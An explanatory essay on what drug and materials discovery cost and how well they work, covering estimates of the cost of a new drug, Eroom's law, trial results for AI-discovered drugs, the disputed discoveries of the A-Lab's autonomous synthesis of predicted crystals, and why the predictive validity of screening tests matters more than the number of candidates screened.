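The best-known estimate, about $2.6 billion per approved drug, comes from DiMasi and colleagues (2016), who used confidential data on 106 products from ten large companies. Wouters and colleagues (2020) used public company reports and estimated about half as much. *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs* explains that only 63 of the 355 drugs the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018 had usable figures, because companies generally don't reveal what they spend on each drug.

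Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) at the research institute RAND found another way around this secrecy in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*. They compared the total research spending of 268 companies with the number of months that patients spent in their trials, and used the result to estimate the cost of developing 38 drugs approved in 2019. The table compares the four estimates, in 2018 or 2019 dollars. All of them include spending on failed drugs and the cost of capital.

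| Estimate | Basis | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | confidential data from large companies | not given here | about $2.8bn |
| Wouters and colleagues | public reports, mostly from small and mid-sized companies | $985m | $1.34bn |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | trial contracts and FDA records | not given here | $879m |
| Mulcahy and colleagues | company spending per month of patient participation | $708m | $1.31bn |

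Part of the gap comes from what each team counts. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that a successful drug's own development costs $173 million on average, including studies after approval. Adding the cost of drugs that failed brings this to $516 million. The final figure of $879 million includes the cost of capital, meaning the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. The team used a rate of 11% a year, which makes a dollar spent ten years before approval count as about three dollars. Mulcahy and colleagues used 8.1%.

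A few expensive drugs pull up average costs. When the RAND team left out two of its 38 drugs, the mean fell from $1.31 billion to $950 million, while the median fell by less than a tenth. The median is a better guide to the cost of a typical drug, and the mean is more useful for estimating total industry spending.

DiMasi's high figure is harder to explain. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* suggests that large companies may have higher clinical costs, and that DiMasi's team assumed lower success rates than Wouters did. In the RAND figures, however, the 20 biggest spenders paid about $6,200 for each month of a patient's participation, while smaller companies paid about $8,500. If large companies do pay more per drug, it is probably because they run more or larger trials. Outsiders cannot check this because the data are confidential.

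All four teams had to estimate the cost of failures, which greatly affects the total. In the RAND study, the median drug's own research cost $150 million, or $708 million after adding the costs of failures and capital. The study also found that a 1% rise in patient-months was associated with a 0.92% rise in a company's research spending. Testing in people therefore seems to account for most of the variation in companies' research spending, although a correlation can't prove that testing causes all of that variation.

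Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that preclinical work makes up only 7% of the cost of developing a successful drug. Its share rises to 40% when the total includes failed candidates and the cost of capital, because companies pay for preclinical work on many candidates that fail, and pay for it early. AI could therefore save a substantial amount by making preclinical work better or faster. But the team took the ratio of preclinical to clinical costs from DiMasi's study, and preclinical work also includes animal tests, which software can't simply replace.

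### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues pointed out that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* puts the total decline in new drugs per dollar at about 80-fold.

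Over the same decades, chemists became far faster at making molecules and screening them against targets, but drugs did not become cheaper to develop. Scannell's team blamed several things, including stricter regulators and competition from older drugs, which stay on the market and become cheap when their patents expire. A new drug that has to improve on a good old one usually offers a smaller benefit, and by the sample-size formula, the required trial grows quickly as the benefit shrinks.

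The steady halving of productivity probably ended around 2010. *Breaking Eroom's Law*, a 2020 paper that Scannell co-wrote, found that productivity had started to rise. The newer cost estimates don't show costs doubling every nine years either, although differences in method make them hard to compare over time. The RAND team used one method throughout and found little change in the real cost of a patient-month between 2014 and 2019.

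There hasn't been a clear recovery, though. The share of drugs that get from phase 1 to approval fell from 10.4% in a 2014 study to 6.7% in Chancellor's. Clinical development took 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025, matching the 2022 peak. The IQVIA Institute reports that trials became longer in 2025 and that the gaps between them grew by three months. Companies could shorten those gaps without any new science.

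### How AI-discovered drugs have fared

No drug that AI discovered or designed had received full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last checked, on 18 November 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis that blocks a protein called TYK2. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it and the Japanese company Takeda is developing it. The FDA is reviewing Takeda's application and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). European regulators are reviewing the drug too.

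In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. More than 90% of the patients who responded still had the benefit at week 60 (AJMC, 2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *EADV 2026* that, in a separate trial against deucravacitinib, another pill that blocks TYK2, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib.

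For a difference as large as 70% against 12%, the sample-size formula gives fewer than ten patients per group. But RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis* reports that one of the two phase 3 trials enrolled 1,108 people. That trial also compared the drug with apremilast, an older pill, and a small trial would have provided almost no information about rare side effects.

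Zasocitinib is a doubtful example of an AI drug. Nimbus combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but scientists already knew the target. Peter Tummino, the company's president of research and development, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. FDA approval would be good evidence for computational chemistry, but much weaker evidence that AI can work out what causes a disease.

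### Success rates by phase

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), at Boston Consulting Group, made the first systematic count of how drugs developed with AI perform in clinical trials. They looked at more than 100 biotech companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in phase 1 and four of ten in phase 2, which are the numbers behind the widely quoted percentages. The count included vaccines, old drugs that AI had matched to a new use, and compounds aimed at targets picked by AI.

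These samples are small. A standard 95% confidence interval for the phase 1 rate runs from about 68% to 97%, so the true rate is probably higher than the recent industry average of 47%. The interval for phase 2, based on only ten results, runs from 12% to 74%, so AI drugs could be much better or much worse than others at that stage.

A later analysis shows a similar pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at emerging biotech companies passed phase 1 over the latest three years, a much higher rate than for programmes without AI at similar companies. In phase 2 the two groups did about equally well. Roland argues that if AI were just pushing weak drugs through phase 1, more of them should fail in phase 2. This is reasonable, but the sample is again small, and success rates across the whole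 industry have not changed.

One explanation is that the two phases test different things. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the body absorbs the molecule and whether people can tolerate it. Phase 2 also tests whether blocking a particular target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI has become good at designing molecules with good drug-like properties but hasn't yet reduced the risk that the biological hypothesis is wrong.

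Some of the phase 1 advantage of AI drugs may also come from choosing easier problems. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Roland also says that the largest share of the programmes used AI to design molecules, typically against known targets. A fair comparison would match AI drugs with ordinary drugs aimed at the same targets.

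Even a real advantage in phase 1 would leave most of the expensive testing in place. If 21 in 24 drugs passed phase 1 and the later rates stayed the same, companies would need to start about eight drugs per approval instead of 15. That would save about $50 million in phase 1 costs and the preclinical work on the seven drugs no longer needed. But seven of the remaining eight would still have to go through phase 2, and two through phase 3. Doubling the phase 2 pass rate would halve the number of drugs entering phase 1 and phase 2 and spare hundreds of patients from taking drugs that don't work.

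Several prominent AI drugs have failed. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that DSP-1181, which Exscientia and Sumitomo developed for obsessive-compulsive disorder, went no further than phase 1 despite a good safety profile. Recursion reported limited efficacy for its drug REC-994, and Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data looked poor, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that a candidate Verge Genomics identified with AI for the nerve disease ALS failed in an early trial. These failures show that a quick design process doesn't protect a drug from the usual problems, but they don't show that AI drugs do worse than others, since about 93% of all drugs entering phase 1 fail.

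### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a better test of AI's contribution than zasocitinib because AI helped choose the target as well as the molecule. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the lung scarring discussed earlier. Software from Insilico Medicine analysed data from patients' tissue, picked out the enzyme TNIK as a target, and generated molecules to block it. A lead investigator says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

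In the phase 2a trial, doctors at 21 sites in China randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and patients tolerated the drug well. It also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. On average, this rose by 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo.

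The result is promising, but each group had only about 18 patients. A few people having a good day at the final test could noticeably shift the average, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. The trial gave Insilico a good reason to run a larger one but couldn't settle whether the drug works.

The first patient in the larger phase 3 trial received the drug in September 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. About 320 patients at 47 centres in China will take either rentosertib or a placebo for a year. The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry.

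*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that Insilico took about 18 months to find the target and develop the molecule, rentosertib, compared with a typical four to five years. That saved around three years. But rentosertib entered phase 1 in 2021, so testing it in people will have taken about eight years by the time the phase 3 results arrive. Even if Insilico had found the molecule immediately, those results would arrive only 18 months sooner.

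## Making a predicted material and proving what was made

A predicted crystal is much cheaper to test than a drug. The test requires no patients, and a laboratory can often mix the ingredients, heat them and examine the product within a day or two. But computers predict crystals far faster than chemists can make them, and chemists can argue for years about what a laboratory has made.

### Hundreds of thousands of untested crystals

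*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) described GNoME, a set of neural networks at Google DeepMind that predict a crystal's energy. Software produced more than a billion candidates, many by swapping elements in known crystals. The team used the networks to pick out the promising ones, then checked those with a slower physics calculation, density functional theory (DFT). The DFT results were then used to train the networks for the next round.

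After six rounds, the team had 2.2 million structures that looked stable compared with the crystals already in databases. Only 381,000 still looked stable when the team also compared the new structures with one another. Other chemists had independently made 736 of these, or about 0.2%, but this isn't a success rate because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

The networks' hit rate rose from less than 6% to more than 80% when they were given a candidate's full structure. But a hit was a candidate that passed a DFT calculation, which is itself a substitute for making the crystal. Researchers have since published attempts to make predicted crystals, usually a few dozen at a time and often from other databases.

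### What "stable" means

A compound counts as stable if its atoms can't reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known substances. Suppose the elements A and B each have an energy of zero, and a known compound AB has an energy of −1.00 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A candidate A₃B could split into two atoms of A and one unit of AB. That mixture averages −0.50 eV per atom over its four atoms, so A₃B has to be below −0.50 eV per atom to count as stable. At −0.45 eV, it would be 50 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom too high.

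The convex hull is the line joining the lowest-energy substances on a graph of energy against composition. Candidates on the hull are stable and those above it are not. A new compound below this line changes the hull and can leave other compounds above it. GNoME's discoveries left at least 5,000 supposedly stable materials above the new hull, and Merchant and colleagues accept that later discoveries could do the same to theirs.

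The hull shows which arrangement of atoms has the lowest energy, but the atoms may never reach that arrangement. In a heated powder, they have to move through solid grains, and they may first form another compound that is almost as stable as the intended one. Little energy is then left to drive the last step.

The calculations also describe crystals at absolute zero, while chemists often make them at around 1,000°C. At absolute zero, each element can have its own set of positions in the crystal, an ordered arrangement. At high temperatures, similar elements tend to mix at random over the same positions, forming a disordered crystal. For two elements in equal amounts, random mixing lowers the free energy by *kT* ln 2 per shared position, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 1,000°C this is about 76 meV. If ordering lowers the energy by less than that, the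 elements will mix.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found this problem throughout GNoME's database. For example, one entry puts terbium and samarium in separate positions, although their ions have the same charge and nearly the same size. They also picked ten stable entries at random and matched each one to a known crystal structure. Some of the known crystals contained different elements, so the matches don't show that all ten compounds were already known. About 11% of the stable entries contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium, which makes them impractical as materials.

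Nobody knows exactly how many GNoME crystals would be disordered. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) found that 39,067 crystals in a subset of 45,195 contain at least two metals with similar atomic sizes, a rough sign that the metals might mix. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) tested 23 entries by calculating the energy needed to swap the similar atoms. In 18 of them, the energy was so low that the predicted order would not survive at room temperature, which was true of none of the ten real crystals used for comparison. But these entries had already failed another plausibility check, so the share across the whole database is probably lower.

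*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) matched only 0.73% of a large GNoME sample to disordered crystals that chemists had already reported. The paper gives this figure as a minimum because databases of real crystals lack many disordered ones.

### Inside the A-Lab

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, uses robots to make predicted compounds from powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes its first long run. The team took its target compounds from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals. Each target had to be within 10 meV per atom of the hull, and the team checked the predictions against Google DeepMind's data. They excluded toxic, radioactive and very rare elements, and any composition that appeared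 in a handbook or a dataset drawn from 24,000 papers. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 were predicted to be stable in air. They chose 57 whose ingredients were easy to get.

For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures proposed up to five recipes. The first used the most common source of each element. For the others, the model adapted recipes for similar compounds, much as a chemist would. For a phosphate of magnesium and nickel, for example, it found a similar compound containing barium and magnesium, and replaced the barium ingredient in that compound's recipe with nickel oxide. A second model set the temperature.

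Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and small ceramic balls, and dried the mixture. They heated it for four hours, let it cool, ground it and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. A neural network then identified the compounds, and another program estimated the amount of each. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the laboratory stopped working on that target.

If a recipe fell short, another program looked for a better one. It recorded which pairs of ingredients reacted and what they formed, so it could skip recipes that would fail the same way. When the A-Lab tried to make CaFe₂P₂O₉, a phosphate of calcium and iron, the first ingredients formed two simpler phosphates, leaving only 8 meV per atom to drive the final reaction. The program then tried other combinations. One formed a different intermediate that left 77 meV per atom, and after more heating the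 target made up 75% of the powder.

The A-Lab made 36 of the 57 targets in 17 days, according to the corrected figures. It tried 353 recipes, almost ten for each target made, and about 30% of them worked. Some targets formed by more than one recipe. Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36. At 57 targets every 17 days, one such laboratory would need about 310 years to try all 381,000 of GNoME's stable crystals.

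Four results were inconclusive and 17 targets did not form, for the following reasons.

| Reason | Targets | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reaction | 11 | Too little energy drove a step in the reaction |
| Error in the calculation | 3 | The target was probably less stable than predicted |
| Evaporation | 1 | An ingredient escaped before it could react |
| Glass | 1 | The sample melted and did not crystallise |
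| Unstable target | 1 | More stable compounds formed instead |

Better technique could fix some of these failures. When the researchers reground samples by hand or heated them to higher temperatures, two of the 11 slow targets formed. But among the 57 targets, they saw no clear link between a compound's calculated stability and whether the laboratory could make it.

### How X-rays identify a powder

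A crystal contains evenly spaced layers of atoms, each of which reflects a little of an X-ray beam. At most angles the reflections cancel out, but at certain angles they reinforce each other and produce a peak. Bragg's law gives those angles:

*λ* = 2*d* sin *θ*

Here *λ* is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between layers and *θ* is the angle between the beam and the layers. By convention, scans show twice the angle *θ*. With the usual copper X-rays, whose wavelength is 1.54 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), layers 4.2 ångströms apart give a peak at about 21.1° on the scan.

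The grains in a powder face in every direction, so one scan can record peaks from many different sets of layers. The positions of the peaks show how far apart the layers are, and their heights depend on which atoms the layers contain. To identify the powder, chemists guess its structure, calculate the scan it should give, and adjust details such as the spacing until the calculated scan matches the measured one as closely as possible. This is called Rietveld refinement. If the powder is a mixture, they have to guess every compound in it.

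A good match shows only that the guess could be right. Different structures can give the same scan, so a chemist who claims a new compound also has to show that no plausible mixture of known compounds explains the peaks equally well.

### The case against the A-Lab's discoveries

The original version of the A-Lab paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly criticised it soon after it came out, then worked with Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton on a full review. The review, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials.

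One of their clearest examples is Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel, which formed after the researchers reground a sample by hand. In the predicted crystal, layers containing both metals alternate with layers containing only magnesium. The two kinds of layer reflect X-rays differently, which should produce a peak at 21.1°. If the metals mix at random, all the layers are alike on average, and the reflections that would make this peak cancel out. The scan showed no such peak. The positions of the other peaks suggested that the powder had the intended three parts magnesium to one part nickel, but with the metals mixed at random. Chemists had been studying such mixtures for decades.

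In other samples, the scan couldn't have shown whether the material was ordered as predicted. Tin and antimony are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost identically, so an oxide of tin, antimony and lead gives nearly the same scan whether it is ordered or not. Chemists had reported a disordered version in the 1980s. For an oxide of magnesium, copper and vanadium, the peak that would have revealed the predicted order lies at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

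Leeman and colleagues counted 36 full successes in the original paper, which are not the same 36 as in the corrected total. They found these problems, and some samples had more than one:

- In 24 samples there was no evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and chemists already knew of a disordered version.
- In 18 the calculated scan was a very poor match for the real one.
- In eight the structure used for the match was different from the predicted one.
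- In three, chemists had already reported the claimed compound itself.

In their view, the laboratory had made only three of its targets as predicted. Two of these belong to the last group in the list. The third, CaFe₂P₂O₉, had none of the listed problems, but other researchers had reported it before the A-Lab paper came out. The critics also pointed out that in seven of the original 41 successes, the target made up less than half of the powder.

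Their analysis had limits. They had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and they didn't claim that their matches were definitive. They also accepted that chemists might still make the ordered compounds by other methods. But whoever claims a discovery has to provide evidence for it, and the paper hadn't provided enough for most of these compounds.

The automated matching was a weak point. According to the A-Lab paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues trained the refinement program on eight scans of a single compound and rewarded it for reducing the mismatch between the calculated and measured scans. Leeman and colleagues argue that a mismatch score is never enough by itself. Slightly wrong peak shapes can raise the score as much as a missing peak, but only a missing peak suggests that the whole structure may be wrong. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the program's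 work was at a "completely novice human level".

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with extra data that he said confirmed the laboratory had made the compounds. According to Chemistry World, he agreed that a person could analyse the scans better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues did not publish a formal correction until January 2026. In *Author Correction* (2026), they explained that by "new" they had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They had reanalysed the scans by hand, and reviewers had checked their work. They removed one target because it had been in the software's training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes out of 57. They confirmed 36 of the 40 and judged the other four inconclusive. They also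 dropped "novel" from the original paper's title.

The correction largely resolves the complaint about poor automated fits. People have now checked all 36 reported successes, and say they could not properly explain the scan for any of them without including the target. The correction also settles the argument about novelty, mostly in the critics' favour.

But it doesn't show that the atoms were ordered as predicted. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. Szymanski and colleagues defend this by arguing that databases like the Materials Project list every compound as ordered, including some that are actually disordered. This standard is reasonable for judging whether a laboratory can make a given mixture of elements into roughly the right crystal, but poor for judging the prediction. Leeman and colleagues point out that order can change how a crystal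 conducts electricity, responds to magnets or speeds up reactions, which are often the reasons for wanting the crystal.

The correction also weakens the paper's claim that its success rate shows calculations are good at finding compounds chemists can make. In the supplement, Szymanski and colleagues list earlier reports of the same or closely related compounds for 44 of the 57 targets. The laboratory made or may have made 38 of these, counting the inconclusive results and the two that needed work by hand. Of the 13 targets with no earlier report, it made or may have made only four, and critics had disputed all four. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the 63% success rate mostly reflects compounds similar to those chemists had already made. The rate for unknown crystals would probably be much lower.

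Corrections also spread slowly. *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, a review published in the same month as the correction, still reports 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. The correction may have appeared too late for the review to take it into account, but the critique was already almost two years old.

### A stricter test

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, counted a prediction as successful only if the ordered crystal formed and nobody had reported the compound before. At the University of Florida, they used an electric arc to melt together the ingredients for 34 predicted compounds, then kept some samples at 1,000°C for a week. Three of the 34 were completely new compounds with a predicted structure. A fourth, whose composition chemists had listed in 1974, formed a previously unreported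 structure, but not the predicted one.

Ten of the others formed disordered versions of the predicted crystals, and 11 separated into several compounds. A model that estimates the chance of disorder from the chemical formula alone had given most of the ten a chance above 50%, compared with about 20% for the three new compounds. So researchers could have avoided many of these failures with little effort. But the model gave several of the 11 that separated only a 1% to 3% chance of disorder, so a compound can pass this filter and still not form.

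The base rate of success depends heavily on which compounds researchers choose. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier team that made 15 out of 16 predicted compounds, all from one well-understood chemical family. Another team tried to make 15 predicted sulfides and selenides and made none. Both teams had used calculations to choose stable candidates.

Checking whether a compound was new also took longer than expected. The Florida team had tried to exclude known compounds, mainly by using database labels, but a more thorough literature search revealed that chemists had already reported three of the compounds the team had made. The Materials Project had labelled one of the three "theoretical" even though it was in the main database of real crystals.

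### Who interprets the results

The price of a test, *t* in the earlier formula, therefore includes both running the experiment and working out what it showed. Suppose a sample costs $100 to make and scan, and an expert's analysis costs $400. If robots did the laboratory work for free, the price would fall by only a fifth, from $500 to $400. Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one if people still have to do the slow analysis.

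The analysis can also require more experiments. To confirm a new compound, Leeman and colleagues want its chemical composition determined as well as its structure. Most methods for measuring composition average over the whole sample, so the chemist first has to make the compound nearly pure. Neutron beams can sometimes distinguish elements that X-rays can't. A single crystal large enough to study by itself gives much clearer evidence than a powder, but the chemist has to find a way to grow one. An eight-minute scan avoids all this work, which is why the A-Lab could get through 353 recipes in 17 days.

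Better software may eventually do the analysis reliably, but software used as a gate would have to be independent of the system that proposed the candidate. The A-Lab's software predicted what each target's scan should look like and then checked whether the product's scan matched. The results were useful for choosing the next recipe, where some errors may only waste a few experiments. But accepting those results as proof that the target was made would mean relying on the same system the gate is supposed to check.

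The A-Lab's more recent work combines robots with human checking. In *The Precursor Genome*, Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026) used the lab to react 46 common ingredients in every possible pair, which took 1,035 experiments. A newer program analysed 1,351 X-ray scans and produced 1,950 possible matches, and experts checked every one. The scans took eight minutes each, or about 180 hours of machine time. If the experts spent ten minutes on each match, the checking would have taken 325 hours, or about eight working weeks for one person.

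## Cheaper stand-ins for the decisive test

Before a phase 3 trial, drug companies put candidates through a series of cheaper tests and drop any candidate that does badly. Each test usually costs more than the last because it more closely resembles treating a real patient.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Whether a molecule has the size and chemistry of a typical drug | Almost everything about the disease |
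| Simulation | How well it might fit the target protein | The rest of the cell |
| Cell assay | Whether it changes living cells | The rest of the body |
| Organoid | Whether it changes a cluster of human cells that behaves like a small piece of an organ | Other organs, and years of illness |
| Animal study | Whether it works in a whole body | Differences between the animal and people |
| Clinical trial | Whether it helps patients | Patients unlike those in the trial |

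The cheapest tests can be very simple. Chemists often use Lipinski's "rule of five", a checklist from 1997, to spot molecules that the gut probably won't absorb, such as those heavier than 500 daltons (the mass of about 28 water molecules). Materials scientists also screen candidates by calculating whether a crystal is stable before trying to make it.

### What a filter saves

Suppose a company has 10,000 candidates, of which 1%, or 100, work. A stand-in test passes 80% of the candidates that work and 10% of those that don't. That leaves 80 working candidates and 990 duds, so about 7.5% of the remaining candidates work. The company now needs about 13 decisive tests for each success, instead of the 100 it would need without the stand-in test.

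At the earlier prices of $1 to generate a candidate and $10,000 for a decisive test, a success cost about $1 million. A filter that costs $100 per candidate lowers that to about $146,000, including $12,500 for the filter itself. The filter would save money even at prices up to about $6,900 per candidate.

The filter also rejects 20 candidates that work. If software can supply more molecules, the company can make up for this by screening 25% more of them. It can't do that if it is screening a short list of existing drugs and only one or two would help. If the filter rejects one of those, the company will probably never find out, because companies rarely test the candidates they rejected.

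### Why better ranking beats more candidates

Many stand-in tests give a score instead of a pass or fail, and the laboratory takes the top scorers forward. The quality of those top scorers depends on how many candidates there were and on the test's predictive validity, meaning how closely its scores track the results of the decisive test. If *r* is the correlation between the two, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match, then

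expected true value of the top scorer = *r* × *E*(*n*)

*E*(*n*) is the expected highest value among *n* random draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve), in standard deviations above the average. It is 3.24 for 1,000 draws and 4.86 for a million. With *r* at 0.3, a candidate that scores 3.24 standard deviations above average is actually about 0.97 above average. The rest of its score came from luck or from qualities that don't matter in the decisive test.

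| Candidates | *r* | Expected true value of the top scorer | Chance that it is in the best 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 1.46 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.62 | 21% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 2.43 | 55% |

Raising *r* from 0.3 to 0.5 improves the result slightly more than testing a thousand times as many candidates. To get the same improvement just by testing more candidates, the laboratory would need about 17 million of them. *E*(*n*) grows slowly because very high scores are so rare, while any increase in *r* raises the result proportionally. A laboratory with $1 million should therefore prefer a $1,000 test with *r* at 0.5 to a $1 test with *r* at 0.3, even though it could afford only 1,000 of the better tests.

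The formula assumes that scores and true values follow a joint normal distribution, that all the candidates come from the same pool, and that the test ranks the best candidates as well as it ranks ordinary ones. The last assumption is often doubtful. A test might separate hopeless molecules from decent ones but be useless for choosing between decent ones. Its correlation with true values across the whole pool would then overstate how well it ranks the top candidates, which the laboratory chooses from.

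### Predictive validity in drug discovery

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, used this kind of reasoning to explain Eroom's law, the long fall in new drugs per dollar of research. They modelled drug discovery as a series of decisions, each based on a score that correlates more or less well with success in patients. They ran the model with good candidates making up either 1% or one in 100,000 of the total. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 did more to increase the share of good candidates among those selected than testing ten times as many candidates. When the correlation was very low, testing more candidates hardly helped. Other distributions often, but not always, gave similar results.

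*Predictive validity in drug discovery*, a follow-up by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, gives an example. If one molecule in 1,000 would work in patients and a company picks the best scorer out of 10,000, raising the correlation between test scores and results in patients from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the chance that its pick works, from 5% to 10%. To get the same gain with the old test, the company would have to screen about 40 times as many molecules.

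Several mediocre tests in a row are a poor substitute for one good test. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, the best tenth of candidates counted as good and each test passed the top-scoring tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 needed 14 candidates for each good one it found, while two tests at 0.7 needed 33 and three at 0.6 needed 70. The single test also passed a smaller share of duds. Adding a test can make the final selection worse if its scores closely match those of the first test but poorly predict outcomes in patients.

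The history of antibiotics fits this argument. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk tested a few hundred dyes on infected mice and found the first sulfa drug. One promising dye worked only after the body converted it into another compound, so a test on bacteria in a dish would have rejected it. In the 1990s companies switched to testing huge libraries of compounds against single bacterial proteins. Scannell and colleagues report that GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 such searches, each with up to 500,000 compounds, and found no broad-spectrum drug worth taking into trials. Many compounds that stuck to an isolated protein could not build up inside a living bacterium.

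If we guess a correlation of 0.8 for Domagk's mice and 0.2 for the protein tests, the formula gives 2.2 standard deviations for the best of 200 dyes and 1.1 for the best of ten million compounds. The later companies also had a harder goal, which was to find drugs that killed many kinds of bacteria, and their libraries contained few molecules of the right type. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap in results, because companies using methods like Domagk's had found many broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and the 1960s.

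A stand-in can work well even if it leaves out a lot. Hepatitis C was very hard to grow in the laboratory, so for years researchers had no good way to test drugs against it. Around 1999 they created "replicons", shortened versions of the virus's genetic material that copy themselves inside cells but can't form a complete virus. Replicons lacked the virus's outer parts but kept the copying machinery that the drugs had to block, so companies could use them to screen large numbers of compounds and improve the best ones. This led to pills that cure most patients.

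Osteoporosis has a good stand-in too. Removing a rat's ovaries makes it lose bone much as women do after menopause, and the rat's response to a drug predicts theirs well. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* reports that 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 55% for all drugs in Chancellor's figures. The success rate is also high because phase 2 trials remove weak drugs and bone loss is easy to measure.

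### Why companies rarely know *r*

Scannell and Bosley's reviewers asked how anyone could estimate predictive validity in advance. The objection is serious. To measure predictive validity directly, a company would have to give patients a broad sample of candidates, including those that did badly in the stand-in test. Companies can't ethically do this, so they see patient results only for the candidates they selected. Even with a fair sample, telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 takes hundreds of candidates, and few diseases have had that many drugs in trials.

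Scannell and colleagues reply that a rough estimate is much better than none. They suggest checking whether a test correctly ranks drugs with known effects, and having experts compare the test with the human disease point by point. One such method takes an expert several weeks to set up for Alzheimer's disease and another week or two for each type of mouse or rat. That is little work compared with a failed trial, but companies don't always do it. A review of documents for 28 drugs about to enter phase 1 found that fewer than a third gave any reason for the choice of animal test.

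Better tests are also hard to profit from. A company can patent a molecule, but if it uses a better test to show that a target is worthwhile, competitors can pursue the same target once the company publishes its trial results. Scannell says in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that scientists who admit their disease model is poor also risk losing funding for their programme. His consultancy has worked for companies that sell disease models, which gives him a financial interest in the argument, but the mathematics is easy to check.

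In the interview, Scannell says it is best to have both quality and quantity, which matches the last row of the table above. Scannell is optimistic about companies that choose a realistic biological test first and then use AI to get more out of it. Scannell worries about companies that choose whichever test is easiest to automate, because an AI system that learns from misleading data will produce wrong answers faster.

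### How stand-ins fail

Simulations are simplified, sometimes in ways that matter. GNoME's calculations, for example, described crystals at absolute zero, so they missed much of the disorder that appears in a hot furnace. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* concludes that simulations should filter candidates but can't replace experiments.

Animal tests can mislead because researchers don't give the drug the way doctors will. Tirilazad was meant to protect the brain after a stroke. In 19 animal studies, the median delay between the stroke and the first dose was ten minutes. In the human trials, which failed, the median was five hours. According to a review that Scannell and colleagues quote, by 2007 at least 883 stroke treatments had shown some benefit in animals and researchers had tried 97 in people, but only aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug clearly worked.

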